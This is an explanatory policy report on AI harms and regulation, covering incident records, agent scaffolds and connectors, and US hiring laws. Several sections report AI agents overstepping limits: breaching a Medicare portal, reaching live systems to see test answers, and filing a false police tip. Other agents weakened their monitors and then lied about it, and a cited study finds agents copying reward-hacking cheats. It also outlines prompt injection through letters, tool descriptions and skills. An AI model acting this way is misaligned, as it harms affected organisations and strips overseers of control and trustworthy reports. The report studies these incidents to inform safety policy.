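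Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in full from 2016 to 2019, compared benefit payments with annual income from tax records, using software that did not involve machine learning. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she claimed unemployment benefit, the software spread her pay over all 26 fortnights. She therefore appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work. The software then treated most of her benefit as a debt, and she had to prove otherwise. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

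No rule on frontier AI would have applied to either system. A rule on AI use might not have covered Robodebt either, since the OECD defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and Robodebt's averaging was plain arithmetic. A rule on consequential decisions, however they are made, would have covered both.

Robodebt also bears on the argument that existing law is enough, because existing law already prohibited it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the legislation, and a tribunal rejected debts based on it in 2017. The department carried on for more than two years after that, until a case reached the Federal Court. People on benefits rarely have lawyers, so the prohibition gave them little protection until someone could enforce it.

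### A hospital tool that looked better to its maker

Epic's sepsis tool is one of the few health cases with good data. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to show that a product can fail where people rely on it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the tool against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the tool missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis. It flagged only 183 cases of sepsis that doctors had not already treated promptly.

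The researchers also found a 63% chance that the tool would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported between 76% and 83% in its own documents.

Any hospital could have run this check before switching the tool on, but few have the statisticians that a university has. Epic could have published results from independent hospitals, and it later revised the tool. Both facts strengthen the case for placing a duty on the product's maker. An academic study revealed the problem, and cases found that way are less likely to enter an incident database.

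### Chatbots and sexual images

The company that develops a consumer chatbot is often also the one that deploys it. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, trained its own models, built the app and ran the service. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters. His mother sued, and so did other families. In late 2025, the company stopped minors from having open-ended chats.

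That change shows that Character.AI could have acted earlier. It could also have checked ages from the start, trained its models to end conversations about self-harm, or alerted parents to them. Parents usually could not see their children's conversations. Regulators can choose whether to regulate how a company like this develops its models or how they are used, but either rule would bind the same firm.

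Futurism reported that Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December 2026, the company announced that the winning bid for its platform at auction was over $32 million and that the sale still needed court approval. Shavell's formula implies that lawsuits have limited influence on a firm that could not pay a large judgment.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026) summarises a private suit in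 which families of victims of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University allege that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. The accused man has pleaded not guilty, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page.

These are allegations, but OpenAI has acknowledged a related fault. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI traced the change to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate approval, which a school or clinic using ChatGPT could not have corrected.

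Sexual deepfakes can come from a big developer's service or from a small app. In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let people make sexualised images of real women and children. One estimate in Booth's article was 6,700 images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the service. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing, steps it could presumably have taken before the update.

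Students who fake pictures of a classmate may use a specialised "nudification" app, a type of app the EU has banned. Such an app can run on an open model, which the model's developer cannot recall. In that case, only the app's maker, the app store and the website hosting the pictures can still act. According to the OECD monitor, in September 2026 New York authorities shut down 12 websites that distributed sexual deepfakes of celebrities.

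### Fraud and espionage

Most deliberate misuse in the records is fraud, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies very few cases as cyberattacks. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that began in 2022 and allegedly used voice-cloning software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 victims. Voice cloning needs much less computing power than a frontier model, so a computing threshold like the one in SB 1047 would not have affected it. Dating apps could have removed the fake profiles, and banks could have questioned the transfers.

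Some firms that could stop fraud neither develop nor use the AI involved. According to Reuters, Meta projected that a tenth of its revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the figure rough and too inclusive. Even if the true share is much smaller, requiring platforms to check advertisers might prevent more fraud than any rule on models.

Cyberattacks are rare in the records but can be much more serious. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said the attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. It also said AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, after which it closed the accounts and warned affected organisations.

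The attackers would have ignored a rule on deployers. Each target could have defended itself but could see only its own part of the campaign, while Anthropic could see activity against all of them because the model ran on its servers. The model's safeguards did not stop the attack from starting, so the case supports requiring developers to monitor accounts and warn victims more than it supports testing before release. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no developer would have been monitoring its activity.

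### When developers' own agents did the harm

In 2026 AI companies themselves became the source of a new kind of incident. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

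The table lists three of these cases and one from an outside testing firm.

| Organisation affected | Who ran the agents | What happened | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government | OpenAI, June | An agent breached a portal for Medicare data | The government heard in September |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, July | Models reached its live systems and saw the answers to their test | Hugging Face noticed and contained the activity |
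| Philadelphia police | Anthropic, July | Claude Haiku 4.5 filed a false tip about unsolved murders | The company took two months to detect and report it |
| Epoch AI | Trajectory Labs, October | Agents tried to break into its website and impersonated staff | Epoch AI published a report in November |

None of these incidents did much damage. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident itself "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported. The police site marked the false tip as spam. But Australian officials did not know about the Medicare breach for about three months, so they could not check for damage or warn anyone during that time. Australia has since announced an AI regulator that will require rapid reporting.

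MacCarthy and Beier are right that AI can do harm before any customer adopts it. In the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, the developer chose the task, gave the agent its access and held the logs.

The four cases are weaker evidence for rules that apply to a model because of its size or abilities. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had been on sale since 2025. Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI that its agents used publicly available frontier models, and the AI Incident Database entry describes the firm as a safety tester, not a developer. In all four cases, a powerful agent had access to the internet and nobody was watching it closely enough. Anthropic's immediate remedy was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An insurer might limit a claims agent's permissions in much the same way.

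A company-wide duty like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover both the unreleased models and the small one, but not Trajectory Labs. A rule for anyone who gives agents access to outside systems would cover all four. The AI Incident Database credits Hugging Face, the target, with both detecting and containing the activity, which also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience.

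OpenAI can list only the incidents its monitoring detects. ABC News reported that on 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied it. If an agent can interfere with the record of its own behaviour, even an honest company may undercount incidents. The EU and California already require developers to report some incidents, but Booth notes that only the most serious qualify, and a false tip that ends up in a spam folder probably would not.

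### Many small harms and a few possible disasters

Each database entry counts once, however much harm it describes. One of the 148 entries from mid-2026 concerns software that skipped or misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another concerns reports that an AI-enabled targeting system played a part in a deadly American strike on a primary school in Iran. The Taiwanese romance scam, which allegedly had 20,000 victims, is also a single entry.

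Severity ratings do not solve this yet. In MIT's pilot, two experts read the same reports of ten incidents and separately rated the harm in each. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The harms that matter most to supporters of frontier rules, such as an engineered pandemic, have not happened and so have no entries. A short calculation shows how little their absence proves. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is

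*(1 − p)^n*.

About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release. Four quiet years rule out only an annual risk *p* above 53% by the usual statistical standard, because at any lower risk they have more than a 5% chance of occurring. A risk of zero fits them best. This calculation assumes that *p* stayed constant, which it surely has not, because the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not.

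A technology that has done little harm so far can also carry a large expected loss. A danger with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, five times that of a faulty product that kills 200 people every year. But there is a 99.6% chance that the danger will kill no one in four years, while the product will kill 800. A regulator who allocated money by deaths so far would then spend everything on the product.

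Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the one-in-a-thousand figure, since they think nobody has an adequate basis for such an estimate. Supporters of use-based rules can add that Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, among the best-documented severe cases, came from simple programs used by powerful agencies. The harm was severe because the agencies had power over people's incomes, and better benefit appeals would have helped with or without AI. On this reading, legislators who put frontier models first are neglecting people who have already lost money, liberty or their homes in favour of people who might be hurt in the future. But a policy based only on recorded harms will always be unprepared for a new kind of disaster, as the first steamboat laws were.

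Supporters of frontier rules treat the agent cases of 2026 as near misses. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied flights that almost crashed, and a model that leaves its test and reaches another company's live systems looks like a similar warning. They say the damage was small because the agents had harmless goals and limited ability, and neither is guaranteed to last. But a false tip to the police is far from a catastrophe, and somebody has to show the steps between them. Supporters also need to say what evidence would change their minds, if years without serious harm would not. A fair test would be whether such incidents become rarer or less serious as models improve.

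People who would divide duties between AI developers and adopters use the count of harms so far as a guide to where most inspectors should work, and treat possible disasters as a reason for precautions before release. This approach is sensible, but it does not settle how a government with 50 inspectors should split them between the two groups.

Better data on near misses would help with that decision. Airlines report incidents alongside the number of flights, so anyone can work out a rate. There is no matching total for OpenAI's 19 cases, which might have come from ten thousand agent runs or a billion.

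## How tools and plugins change what a model can do

Training determines only part of what a model can do. The rest depends on the software around it, which another company often writes. For example, when Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations in 2026, its models stayed the same but could no longer send a false tip to the police.

### From a model to an agent

A model takes in text and produces text. By itself it remembers nothing from one request to the next, and it cannot open a file or send money. Engineers call the program that supplies these abilities a scaffold or harness. In the claims agent, it works like this:

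1. The scaffold sends the model the integrator's standing instructions, the text of a claim, and a list of the connected tools with a description of each.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to fetch the customer's records from 2019 onwards.
3. The scaffold checks whether the agent has permission to do that. If so, it runs the tool and adds the records to the text.
4. The scaffold sends the longer text back to the model, which may ask for another tool. This can happen dozens of times before the model gives a decision.
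5. The scaffold saves notes on the claim and includes them the next time the customer writes. These notes are the agent's memory.

Ordinary software carries out each request, so the model never touches the records system. A limit that the scaffold enforces in the third step therefore holds even if someone has tricked the model. Just telling the model to respect the limit doesn't give that protection.

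Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools, and the scaffold copies the server's descriptions of those tools into the model's input. Whoever writes a description can hide instructions in it. Programmers also share "skills", which are folders of written guidance, often with scripts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that an agent that loads a skill treats the guidance as instructions and runs the scripts.

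Suppose the integrator first sells the claims agent with only the medical-records connector. A fraudster hides an instruction in a letter, telling the agent to pay a certain account. The agent can at most recommend the payment, and a clerk may notice. The integrator then adds the payments connector. The model has not changed and would get the same score on any safety test, but the agent can now follow the instruction and send the money. If the agent handles 500 claims a day and can pay up to €20,000 on each without a signature, as much as €10m could leave the insurer in a day. A €500 limit would reduce that to €250,000, also without changing the model.

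AI models increasingly use action tools, which change something rather than only read or reason. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,000 MCP tools and found that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures are approximate because the study inferred use from downloads. Most action tools suited medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

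### Gains that tests before release can miss

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements "non-model gains" in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They define them as increases in capability that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. This is narrower than "everything after pre-training" because it leaves out the refinement that every developer does before release. They describe three kinds of gain.

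Inference gains come from using more computing power while the model generates an answer. For example, researchers had a small Qwen model repeatedly combine its own draft answers, and it then performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini at a high setting.

AI systems can become more capable through tools, scaffolds, elaborate instructions or further training for a narrow task. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

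Asset gains come from resources that the developer and its testers lack. A government could connect a model to classified data on undisclosed software flaws, or to its own experts' knowledge of nuclear physics. Goemans and colleagues say these gains are very hard to estimate because outsiders cannot test with secret material.

Before release, a developer can test a model with only some of the scaffolds that people will later build. Thousands of integrators then experiment for years, and once one of them publishes a good design, anyone can copy it. An attacker may also use more computing power on a single target than a tester uses on a whole category of risk. The problem may grow as models improve. Goemans and colleagues expect simple tools to add less to a strong model but think complex multi-agent systems may add more.

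One suggestion is that developers test what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is easier than finding the absolute limit of its ability. For example, a developer could give five security experts a month and $100,000 of computing power and record what they can get the model to do. The result would go out of date as people found better methods, so developers would need to watch public leaderboards for these methods and repeat the tests.

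Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if lawmakers turned their attention to other companies. But the paper supports keeping rules on models, and it also discusses rules for whole companies, which would cover Google.

### How much the software adds

An early attempt to measure these gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Test scores in different subjects are hard to compare, so they converted each improvement into training computation. Let *C* be the computation used to train a model, and *C′* the amount that would have been needed to reach the same score without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

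*C′ / C*.

A small model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, on tests of facts and mathematics. On those tests, tools therefore improved Toolformer's results by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

| Technique | Gain on its best-suited tests | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each answer |
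|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser for answering questions | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agent that plans and learns from mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

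Davidson and colleagues estimated that the computation for GPT-4 cost about $50m, so 0.1% of that is $50,000, which a small company could afford. They recommended a "safety buffer", meaning that a developer should add protections before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, in case someone else's improvements raise it to that level.

The gains are rough estimates that Davidson and colleagues calculated from other researchers' published results, and they had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 in arithmetic does not make a model 20 times better trained in general. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models themselves, so a 2026 model comes with abilities that an integrator had to add in 2023.

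More recent studies seem to disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold designed for coding and 34% with a general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold in a small customer-service test lowered GPT-4o's score from 67% to 40%, although that was a difference of four tasks out of 15.

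Other results suggest that the model matters more than the scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Most models on its leaderboard had run in only one scaffold, which makes it impossible to tell whether the model or the scaffold was responsible for the score. Bulut therefore looked at 35 runs in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On a second benchmark, the corresponding shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

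*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, and the model 2.7%. Most of the rest depended on the task or on chance. The scaffold had more effect on how much text the models used, and one model used half as much per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Stronger models may depend less on the scaffold. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 34% to 54% across scaffolds. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines scored 76.8% and a much more elaborate one 77.6%.

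These studies measure different things. Every entry on a coding leaderboard already has a scaffold that can read files and run programs, so Bulut's 14% describes the effect of choosing one working scaffold over another. Scaffolds can explain little of the difference between these entries and still be necessary to complete the tasks. Davidson and colleagues came closer to comparing models with and without scaffolds.

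Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model remains the main constraint. Many impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so a regulator who controlled those models would control most of what the systems could do. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability by adding software, even if the best results still require a frontier model. They say they want to supplement rules on models, not replace them.

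Bulut's results support the objection where the danger depends on a rare skill, such as finding new flaws in software. A better scaffold will not do much for a model that cannot understand the code. But the claims agent can send €20,000 to a thief without any new skill if it has a payments connector and a lax limit. Frontier rules are therefore better suited to dangers that depend on how capable an agent is, and rules on integrators to dangers that depend on what it can access.

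### What the connectors contain

ChatGPT could use plugins in 2023. Since then, the number of connectors and skills has grown far beyond what any one company could write or easily check. *Context Matters* (2026) counted 238,180 different skills across three marketplaces and the code-sharing site GitHub.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and scanned the code of 14,353 of them. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers running on the public internet. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers two skill marketplaces, and *Beyond Maliciousness* compares what skills can do with what their listings declare.

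| Study | Sample | Security faults | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | About 7.6% with a serious fault | About 0.2% with needlessly broad access |
| Padilla | 414 running MCP servers | 68 reportable flaws; 91.8% without OAuth, a common access check | 687 tools, across 640 servers, that can run commands without access controls |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | 26.1% with at least one | 11.8% with a way to gain extra privileges |
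| *Beyond Maliciousness* | 6,309 skill listings | Not the main subject | Most access not declared before installation |

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different faults in different products. Automated scanners also raise many false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's warnings by hand and found that only 56% were right. The table's figures are corrected for this. Without the correction, the share with a serious fault would have been 11.1%. Claims about malice call for similar caution. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites an estimate that one skill in twenty showed likely malicious intent, which would be more than 1,500 of the 31,132. A later study ran suspect skills to see what they did and confirmed 157 as malicious.

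Most of the faults came from carelessness rather than malice. The most common serious fault in Kraishan's census was a server that accepted connections from anyone. The scan found no tool descriptions with openly malicious instructions, though it could not have detected well-disguised ones.

Agents may still have unsuitable permissions even though the figure for broad access is low. A scanner can detect that a connector requests access to every file on a computer, but it cannot determine that a particular insurer's agent needs only two years of records. The insurer or integrator has to judge that.

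**Connectors also change after people install them.** Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or internet address, and 41% had done so while keeping every identifier the same. In 370 cases, a computer at a different address, possibly run by another company, had taken over the server's work. MCP does not notify users who have already installed the connector. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an insurer that approved a connector in March could be sending medical records somewhere else in April without knowing it.

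Few people check any of this. Anyone can publish to the MCP registry, which lacks most of the safeguards of older software registries. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that ClawHub, a large skill marketplace, scans for known malware and uses an AI code analyser, but only after publication. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's popularity and its number of faults, so users cannot rely on popularity either.

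### Agents that copy one another

A model may behave differently among other agents, even if the integrator chooses sound connectors. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to write special code to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke this rule, for instance by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

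In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then kept the model and the rule the same but put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work. Software automatically marked any code in the record that passed the tests as "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked well if the software had not yet accepted the cheat, but once it had, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

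In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When these networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule. Within a single conversation, however, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were about twice as likely to cheat on a new problem as agents that had not.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, all of them involved programming, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Nobody has shown that claims agents would behave the same way, but they could be set up similarly. For example, fifty agents could share a log of closed claims, with software that marks a claim "accepted" whenever every box on the form is full. If one agent invented a missing surgeon's note, the others might do the same.

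A developer that tested the model alone would have seen the 7% but not the 94%. The integrator decides what the agents share and what counts as accepted. A single sentence telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 out of 68 to cheat. Training also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. These results are a reason for developers to test models in groups, and for integrators to test the whole team of agents before selling it.

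### Rules where an agent connects

A rule could apply at the point where a model is connected to a tool, a customer's data or a rented computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while people are using it, based mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. Two more could be ready in two to three years, two need longer research and one is speculative.

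"Ready" here means that a company sells the technology, not that a regulator could depend on it. Ansari judged thirteen of the twenty methods adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself. These are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven methods and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

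**Marketplace review.** A marketplace could examine connectors and skills before listing them. At an hour each, the 238,180 skills would take one reviewer about 130 working years, but ClawHub's 16,755 would take nine reviewers a year, which a successful company could pay for. Automatic blocking would be cheaper but less accurate. Kraishan's scanner flagged 152 servers for a fault that lets outsiders run commands, but the hand-checked sample suggests that only about 26 had it, so blocking them all would have kept out more than 120 servers without the fault.

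A single review would also miss later changes. Kraishan proposes that the registry record each version of a tool's description and ask users to consent again when a server moves to a new address. *Agent Skills in the Wild* calls for every skill to list the permissions it needs. Both proposals would help the insurer more than a badge showing that someone once approved the connector.

**Limited permissions.** The scaffold can restrict an agent's actions regardless of the model's output. For example, it might let the claims agent pay only accounts already on file and require a signature for payments above €500. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that programmers already require a person's approval before an agent acts, log its actions, or restrict it to a list of permitted tools. A law could require such controls for agents that move money or read medical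 records. It would bind first the integrator, which builds the controls, and then the insurer, which could switch them off.

**Identity and logs.** Cloud platforms can usually identify the account that pays for a model, but a bank that receives a payment request may not know which agent sent it or for whom. Goemans and colleagues discuss giving each agent a unique identifier. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of the record of a model's reasoning and tool calls to detect tampering. Ansari rated these signatures among the most robust of the twenty methods, but outside investigators cannot yet check them independently.

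Investigators also need someone to have kept the records. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. A patient who challenges a refusal after four months would need the insurer or integrator to have kept its own logs. A duty to keep logs for as long as someone can appeal a decision would be simple to write and easy to check, although stored medical records would need protection from theft.

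**Duties on cloud hosts.** Many integrators reach models through a few large cloud companies, which can see every request, limit how often a customer sends them, or close the customer's account. Ansari considers ten of the twenty methods central to what these platforms could do, compared with seven for a national regulator, five for an international agreement and one for voluntary action by the industry. Google already applies its own filter to images that customers send to Claude through its cloud. It also keeps requests to certain powerful models, and the models' answers, for 60 days, whatever the model's developer does.

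Ansari compares duties on cloud hosts to rules against money laundering, which require banks to identify customers and report suspicious transfers. Those rules reach millions of people through a much smaller number of firms. Duties on cloud hosts would similarly let a regulator influence thousands of integrators while inspecting only a few companies, which would remove part of the practical advantage of frontier rules.

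A host that examined requests for signs of misuse would intrude on its customers' privacy, because it would also be reading insurers' medical files and lawyers' letters. Goemans and colleagues suggest keeping only the logs that an accurate automatic filter flags, but doubt that widespread monitoring would be legal or commercially workable. Watching only for unusual amounts of computation would be less intrusive, but it might not identify attackers, since a search for software flaws can look like any other large job.

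### Models on private machines

All of these measures are much less effective when someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own hardware. No host can monitor the requests or close the account. The user can write a scaffold without limits, keep no logs, and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. Thresholds based on training computation would not help either, because they do not count what people add after training.

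This is a smaller problem for ordinary businesses than for criminals. An insurer that runs an open model on its own servers can still lose its licence, and its regulator can still require payment limits and records. The duty only has to bind the insurer directly rather than through a cloud company's terms of service.

A criminal will ignore the duty, but the criminal's agent still has to connect to outside services to do certain kinds of harm. A bank can refuse a suspicious transfer, and a laboratory can refuse an order for dangerous DNA. But some preparations for an attack need no connection. An agent on an offline computer can search a copy of a hospital's software for flaws, and the hospital will have no sign of it until the attack begins.

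## How laws on the use of AI have worked

A law on the use of AI can bind an insurer even if the insurer runs an open model on its own servers, but only if the law is in effect and someone checks that the insurer obeys it. Several of the best-known laws of this kind have been delayed and are not yet in effect, so it is too early to tell whether they work.

| Law | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
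|---|---|---|
| US medical-device review | AI in diagnosis and treatment | In force since 1976, before the AI it now covers |
| California's permits for driverless cars | Cars without a human driver | In force since 2018 |
| New York City's hiring-audit law | Software that scores job applicants | In force since July 2023 |
| EU bans | Nine practices | Eight in force since February 2025, the ninth due in December 2026 |
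| Minnesota's "nudification" ban | Software that fakes intimate images | In force since August 2026; xAI is appealing |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Hiring, credit, schools and others | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Important decisions about people | Repealed before it started |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Important decisions about people | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

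### New York City's hiring audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or rank job applicants must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. If *s* is the share of a group's applicants that the software selects, and *s_max* is the share for the group it selects most often, the ratio is

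*s / s_max*.

Suppose the software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.7. American agencies that enforce employment law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.7 and keep using the software.

Few employers published anything. In 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University reported that 155 students had searched the websites of 391 employers for it and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The city's rules cover software only if its score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides a person's conclusion, and each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test. An outsider who finds no audit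 therefore cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it, a situation Wright's team called "null compliance".

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. When the auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, three quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

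Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants learn about the software from the notice, and those who see no notice don't know there is anything to complain about. Employers also had a reason to stay silent, since publishing a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. The fine for staying silent is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. A year of silence could therefore cost more than $500,000, but in Shavell's terms the probability of having to pay it was close to zero. This law failed in operation, and the city could fix much of the failure by widening the definition and sending inspectors.

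### Why Colorado replaced its first act

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which includes unintended differences in how software treats people of different races or sexes. Employers would have had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to improve it, and in 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. The Miami Herald reported that both the technology industry and groups that wanted regulation had criticised the act.

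On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. Two weeks later the federal government intervened on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first intervention in a case against a state's AI rules. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the act required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. xAI also argued that the act restricted free speech.

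Colorado's attorney general joined the other parties in asking for a pause, and a magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

No court ruled on the 2024 act, and no company had to complete an assessment under it, so its history doesn't show whether the assessments would have made decisions fairer. Its repeal shows that the state was unwilling to withstand the opposition to a broad duty to prevent discrimination.

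### What Colorado will require from January

The new act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies if software "materially influences" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

Suppose the Colorado insurer uses a software firm's tool to rank applicants for a clerk's job:

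1. When it supplies the tool, the software firm gives the insurer a description of the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and limitations, with instructions for human review. It must later report any update that is likely to change the tool's results.
2. Before using the tool, the insurer tells applicants about it. A prominent notice next to the application form is enough.
3. The tool ranks one applicant near the bottom and the insurer rejects her. Within 30 days, it must describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language, and explain how she can learn the tool's name, its maker and the kinds of data it used.
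4. She can ask the insurer to correct false data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the original evidence and have the power to overturn the result. The insurer owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and she cannot demand a correction to the score itself.

The software firm and the insurer must both keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated. If the applicant sues for discrimination under older law, the court divides fault between the two companies. The act also voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination, so a large developer cannot use its bargaining power to shift that cost to a small customer.

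None of these steps requires anyone to test whether the tool ranks people fairly. The 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination, whereas its replacement mostly helps people find out about a decision and challenge it. That will be cheaper for companies, and it works well for obvious errors, such as a wrong employment date. It will do less for an applicant whom the tool underrated for a reason that can be detected only by comparing thousands of applications.

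The developer of the general model behind the tool will usually have no duties under the act. The act covers a component's maker only if the maker designed or marketed the component for such decisions, or agreed to that use in a contract. It also does not cover a general chatbot if the maker does not intend it for these decisions and the terms of use forbid using it for them.

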